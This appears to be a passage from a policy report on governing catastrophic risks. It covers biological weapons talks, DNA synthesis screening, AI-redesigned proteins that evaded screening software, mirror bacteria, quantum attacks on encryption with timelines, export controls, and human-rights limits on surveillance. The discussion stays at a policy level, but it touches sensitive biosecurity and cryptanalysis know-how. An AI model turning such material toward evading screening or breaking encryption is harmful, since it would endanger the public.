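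By late August delegates had agreed on 93.5% of the draft text, either formally or in informal talks, according to CBW Events' *The final day of the penultimate session and some reflections* (2026). The figure makes the group look closer to success than it is. Every agreement is provisional until the parties accept the whole report, and the remaining text contains some of their oldest disputes:

- **Trade.** Importing countries want to be able to challenge a refusal to sell them biological materials and equipment. Exporters want to keep that decision for themselves.
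- **Decisions between review conferences.** These conferences happen about every five years. Some governments want the annual meetings to take decisions in between, and others want to reserve that power for the review conference.
- **Verification.** The parties disagree on whether all measures must be legally binding, and the United States questioned that phrase in August. In February it had also tried to confine verification to the ban itself and the duty to destroy or convert existing stocks.

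Decisions again require consensus, so any party can block the draft. Most delegations broadly support it, and the objections in recent sessions came from Iran and Russia (CBW Events, *The Ninth Session of the BWC Working Group*, 2026). Leonardo Bencini, the Italian ambassador who presided over the 2022 conference, warned in August that the whole process risked "imploding" without an agreement. Some delegates have started to wonder about moving part of the work to the 1925 Geneva Protocol, which bans the use of biological weapons.

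The draft would create a scientific advisory body, a mechanism for international cooperation, and another working group to discuss compliance and verification. Even if states adopted it in full, there would be no inspectors soon. NTI's *Biological Risks Are Growing. The BWC is Working to Keep Up* (2026) says these measures will matter only if governments supply the money and expertise to run them.

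### Accidents and the Pandemic Agreement

A laboratory that carelessly lets a pathogen escape does not break the BWC, because it had no hostile purpose. Preventing such accidents is mostly left to national rules. In 2026 the United States adopted a policy on high-risk research (summarised in Homeland Security Newswire's *Our Picks*). Before awarding federal money, officials must now consider what an experiment could lead to, instead of checking whether its pathogen is on a short list.

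The Pandemic Agreement, which WHO's members adopted in May 2025, is the closest thing to an international rule. It would commit parties to strengthen laboratory safety and security so that pathogens do not escape or reach people who would misuse them. Parties would do this gradually, as their resources allow, and the agreement does not provide for inspectors. It could help governments that already want safer laboratories, but would do little to make others act.

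The agreement is not yet open for signature because governments first have to finish an annex on sharing pathogens. The annex would set up a system in which countries quickly share samples and genetic data from pathogens with pandemic potential. In return, they would get access to the resulting vaccines, tests and medicines. In a pandemic, participating manufacturers would offer WHO a fifth of their production, at least half of it as a donation.

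Nine rounds of talks on the WHO pandemic agreement since July 2025 have not produced a text, according to News.at's *WHO meldet Fortschritte bei Verhandlungen über Pandemie-Abkommen*. Negotiators plan three more rounds before the World Health Assembly in May 2027. If they succeed, 60 countries must still ratify the agreement before it takes effect. The United States withdrew from the negotiations in January 2025.

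Sharing also creates a security problem. The data that help a company make a vaccine could help somebody else make the pathogen. UA.News' *Anne-Claire Amprou to be considered for WHO group co-chair post* reports that the African Group has proposed that countries or regional bodies keep control of materials and data, and that manufacturers sign an agreement to get access. The group's aim is fairness, but such agreements would also create a record of who received what. They could also cause delays, which matter a great deal in the first weeks of an outbreak.

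### From a DNA order to its release

Scientists routinely order DNA online from companies that build the sequence and mail it to them. In synthesis screening, the company checks the order and the customer before shipping.

1. **Customer check.** The company confirms who is ordering and whether that person has a plausible scientific reason.
2. **Sequence check.** Software compares the order with databases of dangerous pathogens and toxins.
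3. **Human review.** A biologist examines each flagged order and may ask the customer to explain it. Many alarms are false, since harmless organisms share some genes with dangerous ones.
4. **Decision.** The company releases the order, delays it or refuses it. It may also report the customer to the authorities.

A vaccine laboratory might order part of a dangerous virus for legitimate work. The software should flag the order, and a reviewer who can confirm the laboratory's identity and project would normally release it. The reviewer would need much more information from an unknown customer who placed the same order.

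The human stage is necessary because malicious orders are presumably very rare. Suppose companies receive a million orders, ten of them malicious, and the checks catch 97% of the malicious orders and wrongly flag 1% of the harmless ones. These numbers are illustrative, since nobody knows how many orders are malicious.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Malicious orders | 9.7 | 0.3 | 10 |
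| Harmless orders | about 10,000 | about 990,000 | 999,990 |

Reviewers would have to examine about 10,000 orders to find about ten malicious ones. At half an hour each, that is 5,000 hours, or roughly three full-time jobs for a year. The industry can afford this, though a small company might struggle with its share. Boredom may be a bigger problem than cost, because after a thousand harmless orders a reviewer may not read the next one carefully. Cutting the false-alarm rate to 0.1% would leave only about 1,000 orders to review, so better software would help even if it detected no more malicious orders.

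The example also assumes that all ten malicious customers order from companies that screen.

### Who has to screen

American companies may still sell synthetic DNA without screening it, but recipients of US federal life-sciences funding may now buy synthetic DNA and RNA only from certified suppliers. The White House set this rule in a national policy issued on 5 November 2026, which NTI's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* describes in detail. Certified suppliers must check their customers, screen every order of at least 50 nucleotides (the units that make up DNA and RNA), report flagged orders and keep records for at least eight years.

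The same rules apply to new benchtop synthesisers, machines that print DNA in a laboratory. The machines must block any job that an approved screening system has not authorised, with limited exceptions for offline use. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) will test the screening systems and the suppliers. This is a large change from the 2024 framework, under which suppliers mostly vouched for themselves.

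Under the policy, an institution can lose its federal funding immediately and be ineligible for more for up to five years, sometimes because of a single researcher's violation. However, the policy does not take full effect until October 2027, and it does not cover private laboratories that take no federal money.

Biosecurity experts cautiously welcomed the policy, according to *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定* (王, 2026). Drew Endy of Stanford University called the move from voluntary to verified screening real progress, but he doubted that NIST would get enough money to do its part. Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins University noted that many older benchtop machines remain in use and that the policy only encourages manufacturers to take them back. The White House now relies on a handful of biosecurity specialists to advance the work, down from about 30 at the end of Biden's term, according to UNN's *Trump administration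 fears that AI could facilitate the creation of biological weapons*.

Congress could extend the screening duty to every DNA supplier. U.S. Congress' *Biosecurity Modernization and Innovation Act of 2026* (2026), a bill by Senators Tom Cotton (Republican) and Amy Klobuchar (Democrat), would direct the Commerce Department to write binding rules. It has been with the Senate since January, and the House has its own bill. Both will lapse in early January 2027 unless Congress passes them first, so NTI is already looking to the next Congress. In June the heads of several leading AI companies signed an open letter calling for mandatory screening. Screening would cost those companies little, because DNA suppliers would pay for most of it.

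Elsewhere, the rules are either voluntary or unfinished.

| Rule | Whom it covers | Legal force |
|---|---|---|
| US national policy, November 2026 | Recipients of federal life-sciences funding and, through them, their suppliers | A condition of funding, fully in effect from October 2027 |
| US Senate and House bills | Suppliers, including those with only private customers | Proposals |
| UK screening guidance, October 2024 | Suppliers and users of synthetic DNA and RNA in Britain | Voluntary |
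| EU Biotech Act, which the European Commission proposed in December 2025 | Suppliers in the EU market | Would bind them once the European Parliament and member states adopt it |
| ISO 20688-2, a 2024 standard from the International Organization for Standardization | Any producer of synthetic genes that chooses to follow it | Voluntary, unless a law or contract requires it |

The ISO standard covers the production and quality control of synthetic genes, including screening. Governments can use its wording in their own laws, so that a supplier does not need a different system for each country where it has customers.

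### The suppliers that do not screen

Many large suppliers screen voluntarily and pay for it themselves, so a competitor that doesn't screen can deliver faster and charge less. This is one reason major American suppliers have asked Congress to regulate them. *Biosecurity Modernization and Innovation Act of 2025* (2026), by the advocacy group ARI, quotes Emily Leproust, who heads the DNA supplier Twist Bioscience, as saying that most companies in the industry are good actors but some are not.

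National law would not close the gap completely, because a buyer can order from abroad. About 34% of the world's DNA suppliers are in China, according to ChinaTalk's *How the US and China Can Cooperate on AI Biorisk*, which recommends putting screening on the agenda of the US–China talks on AI. Screening would suit those talks better than most topics, because neither government would have to slow its AI companies or reveal what its models can do, and neither has an obvious interest in selling pathogen DNA to strangers.

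*Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point* (Hopkins, 2026) suggests that screening could spread without a treaty if the United States required it of every company selling to American customers, because foreign suppliers would adopt it to keep the business. That should work on companies that export to America, but the requirement gives small suppliers that sell only at home no reason to change, and those may be the companies that matter most.

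In *Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain*, Monrad, Janika and Tessa (2026) set targets for 2030 on behalf of the funder Sentinel Bio. They want more than 80% of suppliers to screen both orders and customers, and 90% of suppliers to recognise dangerous sequences in realistic tests. If the second figure applied only to companies that screen, about 72% of all suppliers would catch a dangerous order. That would strongly deter buyers who didn't know which suppliers would miss the order, but would do little to deter those who did. They therefore also want public information to leave malicious buyers unsure which suppliers would catch them, although this also makes it harder for honest customers to avoid careless suppliers.

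### What AI changes

Screening software has traditionally checked for sequences that resemble known dangerous ones. AI design tools weaken that approach because they can propose proteins that should work like natural ones but have different sequences.

In a study published in *Science* in October 2025, Bruce Wittmann of Microsoft and colleagues used openly available AI software to redesign 72 proteins of concern. They ran the resulting variants, more than 70,000 in all, through four screening programs, which did not detect them reliably. The researchers then worked with the programs' developers on updates, after which the software caught on average about 97% of the variants most likely to keep their function.

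The researchers did all of this on computers and made none of the proteins, so the study does not show how many variants would have worked. The 97% also does not describe screening in everyday use, where companies run different software and some run none. More encouragingly, the developers could fix much of the weakness once they knew about it. The researchers shared the most sensitive data only with people an independent organisation had approved.

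Regulators had already begun to move from judging DNA sequences by resemblance to judging them by function. The previous American standard was due to make that change on 13 October 2026, but the guidance on how to comply had not appeared by early October, according to *New DNA Screening Standard Has No Clear Playbook* (Ram, 2026). The November policy replaced that standard three weeks after the deadline and assigned NIST to define which sequences count as dangerous.

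A separate worry is that chatbots could guide untrained people through laboratory work. The research organisation Active Site tested this in a randomised trial in the summer of 2025 and published the results in 2026. In the trial, 153 novices attempted a series of laboratory tasks that stood in for building a virus, some using AI models and the internet and the others using the internet alone. In the AI group, 5.2% completed the core sequence of tasks, compared with 6.6% of the internet-only group.

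Those percentages correspond to four and five people. With so few successes, the trial could have missed a moderate effect in either direction. By a rough calculation, the 95% range for the difference runs from 9 percentage points worse to 6 points better with AI, and a 6-point improvement would almost double the success rate. The AI group also did somewhat better on four of the five individual tasks, though chance could explain that.

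The trial is good evidence that mid-2025 models did not turn most novices into competent virologists, but it cannot show what later models would do. SecureBio and RAND, two research organisations, studied transcripts of the participants' conversations and found that the models often gave wrong advice, according to a later edition of Homeland Security Newswire's *Our Picks*. Better models might not have helped much if the only obstacle had been manual skill, which people learn by practice, but developers can reduce wrong advice. The trial also provides no evidence about trained biologists, who might use AI quite differently, and nobody appears to have published a comparable trial with 2026 models.

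### Proposals to limit biological AI models

Some AI models learn from DNA or protein sequences rather than mostly from ordinary text, and biologists use them to design new molecules. The chair of the BWC working group opened its August session by citing recent reports of AI-designed viruses unlike any in nature. *Deterrence by Resilience* (Sherwood-Randall, McQuade and colleagues, 2026) deals separately with biological data, biological AI tools and DNA synthesis. A government could restrict any of the three.

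In 2023 US President Biden ordered developers to report any AI model that took more than 10^26 operations to train, or more than 10^23 if it was trained mainly on biological sequences. The lower threshold reflected a belief that biological models could be dangerous at a much smaller size. A thousand H100 chips running at 40% of their capacity would perform 10^23 operations in about three days. The order required only reports, and President Trump revoked it in January 2025.

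**Limits on training data** would keep the most sensitive information about pathogens out of such models. The Arc Institute, a research organisation in California, voluntarily left viruses that infect humans, other animals and plants out of the training data for its Evo 2 model. Others have suggested that universities and companies should give only vetted scientists access to the riskiest data or tools.

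Many scientists object that the same information is needed to design vaccines and recognise new outbreaks, and that a vetting system would favour rich, well-connected institutions. In 2024 more than 100 protein-design researchers signed a statement that the benefits of current tools far outweighed the potential for harm. They promised, among other things, to buy DNA only from suppliers that screen orders. That promise supports controlling the step where a design becomes a physical object, which leaves research on a computer mostly unrestricted. But suppliers that don't screen leave that step uncontrolled, so the case for restricting models is stronger if governments fail to regulate suppliers.

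An international agreement on such models seems unlikely any time soon. Lewis (2026), in *Negotiating AI Limits and Biological Weapons*, calls demands for a treaty on AI and biological weapons "disconnected from reality". The BWC's history partly supports this view, since its parties have not agreed on how to verify compliance with even the ban they accepted in the 1970s. Adopting matching national rules for DNA suppliers would require much less trust between countries.

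### Mirror life

Many of the molecules in living things could exist in two forms that mirror each other, like a left and a right hand. Life on Earth uses only one form of each of its main building blocks. Proteins consist almost entirely of left-handed amino acids, and DNA contains right-handed sugars. A mirror bacterium would be made of the opposite forms. Nobody has made one, and the scientists most worried about it think it is at least a decade away.

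In December 2024, 38 scientists warned in *Science* that a mirror bacterium might cause exceptional harm. Immune systems recognise many germs by the shape of their molecules and might not respond to a mirror bacterium's reversed molecules. The viruses and other organisms that limit natural bacteria might also be unable to attack it. It could then spread through people, animals and plants. The scientists, some of whom had hoped to build mirror cells, proposed that nobody should create such an organism unless strong evidence showed it to be safe, and that funders should not pay for attempts.

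The Biological Weapons Convention (BWC) would not stop a scientist from building a mirror bacterium out of curiosity, because it bans making one as a weapon but allows work with a peaceful purpose. A rule on mirror life would have to forbid the organism itself, whatever the maker's purpose, much like a red line in AI.

Critics object that the danger is theoretical and that a rule now could hold back useful chemistry. Individual mirror molecules cannot reproduce, and some could make good medicines because the body breaks them down slowly. The 38 scientists do not want to stop that work. Critics also doubt that a mirror bacterium could find enough food, since many of the molecules around it would have the wrong form, but the scientists argue that some bacteria need few nutrients that have a left or right form.

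The hardest disagreement is over the intermediate steps toward a mirror cell. A mirror ribosome, a reversed version of the machinery that builds proteins in cells, would make mirror drugs easier to produce but would also bring a complete mirror cell closer. Ting Zhu, a biochemist at Westlake University in China whose team makes mirror-image molecules, has argued against halting such research. A ban on complete mirror cells would disrupt almost no existing work, since no laboratory or company depends on them. It would be much easier to agree on now than after a laboratory has worked for ten years and come close to making one.

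## Rules for quantum computing

Banning large quantum computers would sacrifice much greater benefits than banning mirror cells, because these computers may help chemists design medicines and materials. Governments have shown little interest in such a ban. Most of their rules are meant to replace the encryption that a large quantum computer would break.

### How a quantum computer would break encryption

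Public-key cryptography lets two people who have never met agree on a secret key over an insecure connection. Digital signatures, which prove who sent a message or a software update, rely on similar mathematics. Billions of people depend on a small set of these methods, as LaMacchia, Campagna and Gropp point out in *The Post-Quantum Cryptography Transition* (2025).

In RSA, one of the most common encryption methods, a user publishes the product of two very large secret prime numbers. Anyone can encrypt a message with the product, but reading the message requires the primes. The product in RSA-2048 has 617 digits, and no known method lets an ordinary computer factor it in a useful amount of time.

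In 1994 the mathematician Peter Shor showed that a quantum computer could factor a number by finding how often a sequence repeats. To factor 15, for example, one can divide successive powers of 7 by 15 and keep the remainders. These are 7, 4, 13 and 1, repeating every four steps. Raising 7 to half of four gives 7², or 49. The numbers on either side of 49 are 48, which shares the factor 3 with 15, and 50, which shares the factor 5.

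For a real RSA key, an ordinary computer would never reach the repeat. A quantum computer can hold a very long stretch of the sequence in one combined state, then make the wrong answers cancel out so that a measurement reveals the repeat length. A variant of the method breaks elliptic-curve cryptography, the other common public-key system. Symmetric encryption, which scrambles the data once both sides share a key, should mostly remain secure, according to MeriTalk's *NIST Finalizes Post-Quantum Road Map as Agencies Face 2030 Deadlines*.

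Spies can record encrypted traffic today and decrypt it once they have a quantum computer capable of doing so, a tactic called "harvest now, decrypt later". The US National Security Agency (NSA) says adversaries are already doing this, according to CBS News' *NSA urges agencies to strengthen defenses*. Forging a digital signature, by contrast, requires a working quantum computer at the time of the forgery. *Execution of the Migration to Post-Quantum Cryptography* (Vought, 2026), a White House budget office memo, warns that anyone who had one could impersonate people or take control of devices.

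### How large a machine, and when

Qubits are the basic units of a quantum computer, and roughly one in a thousand operations on them produces an error. Engineers therefore have to combine many physical qubits into one reliable "logical" qubit. Estimates of the size of machine needed to break RSA-2048 encryption are usually given in physical qubits, and these estimates have fallen quickly.

| Published | Physical qubits | Running time | Type of machine |
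|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 20 million | 8 hours | Superconducting |
| May 2025 | Under 1 million | Under a week | Superconducting |
| February 2026 | Under 100,000 | About a month | Superconducting, with more links between qubits |
| March 2026 | 26,000 | About seven months | Neutral atoms held by lasers |
| October 2026 | 23,000 | 3.14 days | Superconducting "cat" qubits |

The first two estimates make similar assumptions about hardware, so the twentyfold drop between them mostly reflects better algorithms and error correction. Craig Gidney of Google published the second in *How to factor 2048 bit RSA integers* (2025). The later figures depend on machines that are harder to build or less well tested. The design in *The Pinnacle Architecture* (2026) needs each qubit to connect to ten others. In *Securing Elliptic Curve Cryptocurrencies against Quantum Vulnerabilities* (2026), Google researchers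 object that nobody has extensively simulated the design's error correction. They think a simpler machine with half a million qubits is a more feasible way to break elliptic curve cryptography.

The March figure comes from Live Science's *Quantum computers need just 10,000 qubits*. The number in that headline is the size of the smallest machine that could run the attack at all. *Shor's algorithm compiled on cat qubits* (Pappalardo, 2026) gives a figure of 23,000, but it assumes that one of the two main kinds of error never happens. Without that assumption, the number is about 45,000.

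AI has started to contribute too. In November 2026, *Reducing RSA-2048 Factoring Resources Below One Billion Toffolis* (2026) described circuits designed with a language model. They need 63% fewer of the most resource-intensive operations than the lowest count in a competing paper, but 1,113 more logical qubits.

Today's largest machines have somewhat more than 1,000 physical qubits, according to HuffPost Greece, and one laboratory has an array of 6,100 atoms that it has not yet fully used. Qubit counts alone understate how far these machines are from breaking RSA encryption, because the attack also needs low error rates and days or months of continuous operation. IBM plans a machine for 2029 with 200 logical qubits that can perform 100 million operations, while recent designs for attacking RSA need at least 1,400 logical qubits and about a billion operations.

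Nobody can reliably predict when the machine will arrive. Google and some others in the industry say it could be as early as 2029, while many experts expect it in the 2030s, according to National Law Review's *Quantum Readiness Is a Boardroom Issue*. A government could also build one in secret.

### Mosca's inequality

Michele Mosca, a mathematician at the University of Waterloo in Canada, reduced the planning problem to three numbers. Let *x* be the years that data must stay secret, *y* the years that migration to new encryption takes, and *z* the years until a code-breaking machine exists. Some data will be exposed if

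*x* + *y* > *z*.

Suppose the data must stay secret for 10 years, migration takes 7 years and the machine arrives in 12 years. That leaves 10 + 7 − 12 = 5 years of exposure.

The last message sent under the old encryption, in year 7, must stay secret until year 17, but an attacker who recorded it can read it from year 12. A message from year 3 is exposed for only one year, and anything sent before year 2 is safe. To avoid all exposure, the owner would have to finish migrating in two years instead of seven.

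Seven years may be optimistic. Help Net Security's *NIST starts the countdown to retire quantum-vulnerable encryption* (2026) notes that previous cryptographic migrations took 10 to 20 years. If this one took 15 years, the exposure in the example would be 13 years.

The inequality can also help judge official deadlines. The United States wants its most sensitive civilian systems to use new key-exchange methods by the end of 2030. If data sent with the old methods just before then must stay secret for ten years, it would be safe only if no quantum computer could break those methods before the end of 2040. Ann Dunkin, a former chief information officer of the US Department of Energy, called even the new American timetable "way too late" in FedScoop's *Agencies have four months to finalize quantum-ready migration plans*.

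For signatures, *x* is close to zero, because an old signature on a message rarely needs the same protection. Owners mainly have to finish migrating before the quantum computer arrives, though they may have to replace equipment that has signature checks built into its hardware.

Using Mosca's inequality means treating three guesses as known values and assuming that somebody recorded the data and will pay to decrypt it. The inequality also shows that migrating to new encryption protects future messages but not copies that a foreign intelligence service already holds.

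### Standards and deadlines

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published three post-quantum cryptography standards in August 2024. ML-KEM establishes shared keys, while ML-DSA and SLH-DSA produce digital signatures. NIST chose them through an open competition in which cryptographers from many countries submitted designs and tried to break one another's, so the standards had international authors.

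Most governments have since built their migration plans around similar dates.

| Measure | Origin | Main dates | Legal force |
|---|---|---|---|
| US order and budget memo, June 2026 | National | Priority systems: keys by end of 2030, signatures by end of 2031; the rest by 2035 | Binding on federal agencies, with separate rules for national security systems |
| EU roadmap, June 2025 | Regional | Start by end of 2026; high-risk uses by end of 2030; most others by 2035 | Recommendation to member states |
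| UK timeline | National | Plan by 2028; highest priorities by 1 January 2031; finish by 2035 | Guidance |
| G7 call to action | International | Five priorities, including national strategies | Not binding |

The G7 text is the only fully international measure in the table, and in it the G7 only urges governments and organisations to act, according to ExecutiveGov's *CISA, G7 Urge Post-Quantum Cryptography Action*. No treaty requires a state to migrate to post-quantum cryptography. The dates converged largely because software crosses borders and suppliers want to build one version. American purchasing rules also affect foreign companies that sell to the US government, and the June order directed the State Department to encourage other governments to migrate, as SecurityWeek reports.

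Purchasing rules may speed the move to quantum-safe encryption more than roadmaps do. Infosecurity Magazine's *How Cybersecurity Vendors Are Preparing for the Post-Quantum Era* reports that in 2027 France's cybersecurity agency will stop vetting products that lack this encryption, so that approved quantum-safe products are available to buyers by 2030. Google, Microsoft and Cloudflare plan to finish adopting quantum-safe encryption by 2029.

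The convergence is incomplete, as South Korea has picked its own algorithms and China is developing its own standards. Governments also disagree about hybrids, which combine an old method with a new one so that an attacker has to break both. Germany's cybersecurity agency recommends them for almost everything, but Vought's memo calls them an "intricate and resource-intensive stopgap". Companies at a meeting recorded in *PQC Dialogue with Government Stakeholders* complained that missing or conflicting government advice was holding them up.

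The American dates may soon change again. According to Biometric Update's *NIST plans faster phaseout of quantum-vulnerable cryptography*, NIST said on 3 December 2026 that it would publish a faster timetable for retiring the old methods, but it gave no new dates. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre kept its own timeline the same day and advised most users to take a "measured approach".

### A catastrophic risk or a security problem

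Some people consider quantum computing a catastrophic risk in its own right because so much depends on the same few cryptographic methods. A government that secretly built the first quantum computer able to break them could read its rivals' military messages. It could also forge the signature on a software update for power stations or hospitals, and their computers would install the update as genuine. Some of those computers will still be in use decades from now.

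Early machines would probably be too slow to attack everything at once. On Pappalardo's figures, one machine running continuously could recover about 116 RSA-2048 keys a year. Elliptic-curve keys would take up to an hour each, so it could recover at least 8,700 of those a year, but most secure web connections use a new key every time. The owner would have to choose targets carefully, though recovering the right signing key could still do great damage. The owner would also have good reason to keep the machine secret and use it for spying.

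The other view is that this is a security problem with a known remedy, since owners of computer systems can upgrade their encryption on their own. But nobody has proved the mathematics behind the new encryption secure. SIKE, a candidate in NIST's competition, withstood years of study before two researchers broke it in 2022 in about an hour on an ordinary computer.

A more serious test came on 30 November 2026, when Anthropic published a quantum attack on some kinds of lattice cryptography. A lattice is a regular grid of points in many dimensions, and finding certain points in it is very hard. ML-KEM and ML-DSA keep their keys small by using lattices with extra structure, and the attack exploits that kind of structure. An internal Claude model produced the findings, according to MeriTalk's *Anthropic Research Reinforces Case for Post-Quantum Migration*.

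Twenty-one independent cryptographers reviewed the work and found that it falls far short of breaking either standard. At the sizes in use, the new attack takes much more computation than older attacks that are already impractical. According to IT-Administrator's *Anthropic rüttelt an Post-Quanten-Kryptografie*, even 2^1000 quantum operations would not come close to breaking the smallest versions. The attack gains most when designers enlarge the blocks that make up the lattice, but the two standards keep the block size fixed and add more blocks.

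The group expects others to improve the attack soon. It still recommends migrating, because a far smaller quantum computer could break the methods most people use today. It also recommends hybrids and systems that can switch algorithms quickly. NIST has a signature standard that does not depend on lattices, but ML-KEM is its only finished standard for establishing keys. In 2025, NIST chose HQC, which is based on different mathematics, as a backup, according to ExecutiveGov's *NIST Issues Post-Quantum Cryptography Transition Report*. Finishing HQC seems urgent because key establishment protects recorded traffic.

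This evidence better supports the view that quantum computing is a security problem. Mass harm would require a quantum computer's owner to attack critical systems that nobody had upgraded. The risk would look much worse if somebody also broke the new encryption methods, or if hospitals and grid operators in poorer countries could not afford to migrate. Both possibilities are reasons to spend public money on alternative algorithms and on help for operators who cannot pay, but not to ban quantum computers.

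### Export controls on quantum hardware

Spain, France, Britain, Canada and the United States were among the countries that introduced export controls on quantum computers in 2023 and 2024. Their thresholds were almost identical and started at 34 qubits with very low error rates. Exporters need a licence to send computers above the threshold to many destinations.

Governments normally agree on export control lists through the Wassenaar Arrangement, a voluntary group of 42 states that works by consensus. Russia is a member and can block additions, so other members coordinated their own controls on quantum computers outside it. These controls are national laws, and no treaty requires them. In 2025 the EU added quantum computers to its common control list, which made the controls EU law for its member states.

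Governments use export controls to try to increase *z*, the time until a rival has a quantum computer that can break encryption, which could help everyone still migrating to quantum-safe encryption. But 34 qubits is a very low threshold for that purpose, since an ordinary computer with about 275 gigabytes of memory can simulate 34 perfect qubits. Governments presumably chose it to slow the spread of know-how as well.

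Researchers object that the controls slow science. Quantum laboratories recruit worldwide and buy specialised refrigerators and electronics from a few suppliers. Under American rules, showing controlled technology to a foreign colleague can count as an export. The United States eased this rule with a general permission that covers many foreign staff, though employers must report on some of them. It is hard to measure how much research the controls have prevented.

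The controls also don't restrict much of what has brought the danger closer. Better algorithms and error correction account for a large part of the fall in the estimates, and anyone can read the published papers. China has the most reason to build its own supply chain, and it has a large state programme. If the controls also end scientific contact, Western governments will know less about that programme's progress, and the estimate of *z* they use for planning will be worse. Controls make more sense for a few hard-to-copy components than for whole fields of research.

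### Principles and an international agency

In 2024 an international group led by the legal scholar Mauritz Kop published ten principles for responsible quantum innovation. Under these principles, developers should build in security, anticipate misuse and be as open as possible but as closed as necessary. The World Economic Forum published a broader set in 2022, and both sets are voluntary.

General principles such as the advice on openness leave much undecided. When Google's researchers published their elliptic-curve estimate in March 2026, they withheld the full attack for safety reasons. This made the attack harder for others to copy, but it also made the result harder to check. Reasonable people could cite the same principle to support either publishing or withholding the attack, and Google made the choice alone. A more useful rule would specify who must see such a result before publication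 and how long they have to respond.

Kop has also proposed an international agency for quantum technology and AI, modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency. Large quantum computers are rare enough for inspectors to count, but it is unclear what else they would look for, since a machine that can break codes can also simulate chemistry. The states most likely to build a code-breaking machine would also have to open their intelligence agencies to foreign inspectors, and they have no obvious reason to agree while they can protect themselves by upgrading their encryption.

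The case for an agency without inspectors is stronger. It could handle warnings when somebody finds a weakness in a standard, and help poorer countries migrate to post-quantum encryption. The review of Anthropic's attack was improvised. Anthropic showed its results to several cryptographers on 16 November, and by the weekend before publication there were public rumours that AI had broken commonly used encryption, as Infosecurity Magazine's *Experts Urge Firms to Continue PQC Transition Amid Anthropic Rumors* describes. A permanent panel with a secure channel to every government could have told them within days that their systems were not in immediate danger.

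## Protecting individual liberties

Most rules against catastrophic risk require someone to collect information about other people. DNA suppliers learn what their customers are working on, and inspectors in a data centre may see who rents the chips and what they compute. Post-quantum cryptography is a rare exception because it both makes people safer and keeps their messages private.

### Conflicts and common ground

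The cost to liberty depends on how many people a rule covers and how much it reveals about each of them.

- **Identity checks** on buyers of DNA or computing power end anonymous purchases. The records that certified American DNA suppliers must keep could reveal which laboratories were pursuing which unpublished ideas.
- **Monitoring of data centres** may expose customers more than owners. The chips could be processing medical files, a newspaper's documents or private conversations with a chatbot.
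- **Limits on publication** stop researchers from sharing methods or model weights, and stop everyone else from checking or building on them.
- **Surveillance to find hidden projects** is potentially the most intrusive, because investigators do not know where to look and may intercept the messages of many innocent people.

Mass surveillance doesn't always work. After the attacks of September 2001, the US National Security Agency collected records of Americans' phone calls in bulk to look for terrorists. In 2014 a federal oversight board reported that it had found no case in which the programme made a concrete difference to a counterterrorism investigation. A search for secret AI projects might do better, since a large data centre leaves more traces than a phone call, but a government should have to show that it would before getting such powers.

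A red line on mass surveillance, which the Global Call for AI Red Lines suggested, would protect both liberty and safety. A government that can watch everybody can find its opponents before they organise, and a tyranny that nobody can remove is one of the catastrophes these rules are supposed to prevent. Protecting whistleblowers also serves both aims, because they can expose a hidden project without anyone reading the public's messages.

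### The human-rights test

The International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, a 1966 UN treaty with more than 170 parties, protects privacy in Article 17 and freedom of expression, including the freedom to seek, receive and publish information, in Article 19. The United States is a party, but China signed in 1998 and has not ratified it. The International Covenant on Economic, Social and Cultural Rights protects the freedom needed for scientific research. China has ratified that covenant but the United States has not, so neither covenant binds both leading AI powers.

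Governments may restrict expression if they meet certain conditions. The UN Human Rights Committee, the group of experts that monitors the Covenant, has explained these conditions, and European Audiovisual Observatory's *Human Rights Committee* summarises them:

1. **Legal basis.** A law must provide for the restriction, and people must be able to tell from it what they may not do.
2. **Legitimate aim.** The Covenant lists the permitted aims. According to Resource Centre on Media Freedom in Europe's *General comment No. 34 on Article 19 ICCPR*, they are the rights and reputations of others, national security, public order, public health and morals. Preventing mass deaths clearly fits.
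3. **Necessity.** The restriction must help against the threat, and no less intrusive measure may be available that would work as well.
4. **Proportionality.** The benefit must justify the harm to people's rights.

Article 17 instead forbids "arbitrary or unlawful" interference with privacy, without listing aims that could justify interference. But the committee has applied a similar test, for example in a 1994 case against Australia over a Tasmanian law that made gay sex a crime.

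A government must show that a restriction is necessary even when the possible disaster is enormous. The UN Human Rights Committee expects it to identify the precise threat and show a direct connection between that threat and whatever it wants to restrict. This is difficult for AI because governments may have to act before the evidence of a risk is clear. One reasonable response is a rule that expires after a few years unless the legislature finds new evidence and renews it.

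Opinions get stronger protection than publications. The Human Rights Committee allows no restriction on holding an opinion, including a scientific one (EU Agency for Fundamental Rights, *Human Rights Committee, General comment No. 34 (2011)*). A government might therefore be able to stop a researcher from publishing a new training method, but it may not punish her for believing that somebody should build superintelligence.

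Article 4 of the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights lets a state suspend some rights once it has officially proclaimed an emergency that threatens "the life of the nation". The state may do only what the situation strictly requires, and its measures may not discriminate solely on grounds such as race, sex or religion. It may never suspend certain protections, including the right to life, the bans on torture and slavery, and freedom of thought.

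Privacy and expression are not on that protected list, so a government facing an out-of-control AI system could suspend parts of both, but only temporarily, because the committee treats emergency measures as temporary. Restrictions that support a decades-long halt like the one MIRI proposes would have to pass the ordinary test.

### Identity checks at different sizes

Suppose a law requires cloud companies to verify the identity of any customer who rents more than a set amount of computing power for one project. The US Commerce Department proposed a similar rule for foreign customers in January 2024. Whether the law passes the human-rights test depends heavily on the amount.

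An H100 chip running at 40% of its capacity performs about 1.4 × 10^18 operations an hour, so 10^24 operations take about 690,000 chip-hours. At an illustrative rental price of $2.50 per chip-hour, that costs $1.7 million. The table applies the same arithmetic to other thresholds. The typical buyers and the verdicts are rough judgements.

| Check applies above | Rental cost | Typical buyers at that level | Does the rule pass? |
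|---|---|---|---|
| 10^24 FLOP | $1.7 million | AI companies, a few research institutes | Yes |
| 10^23 FLOP | $170,000 | Start-ups, well-funded university groups | Probably |
| 10^22 FLOP | $17,000 | Many small firms and academic groups | Doubtful |
| 10^20 FLOP | $170 | Students and hobbyists | No |

With the threshold set at 10^24, the rule passes easily. A statute can specify the threshold and what officials may do with the records, and security is a legitimate aim. The identity check is necessary because a cloud company cannot refuse or report a dangerous customer without knowing who the customer is. The intrusion is small because nearly all the buyers are businesses that already receive invoices in their own names, and the Covenant protects individuals rather than companies.

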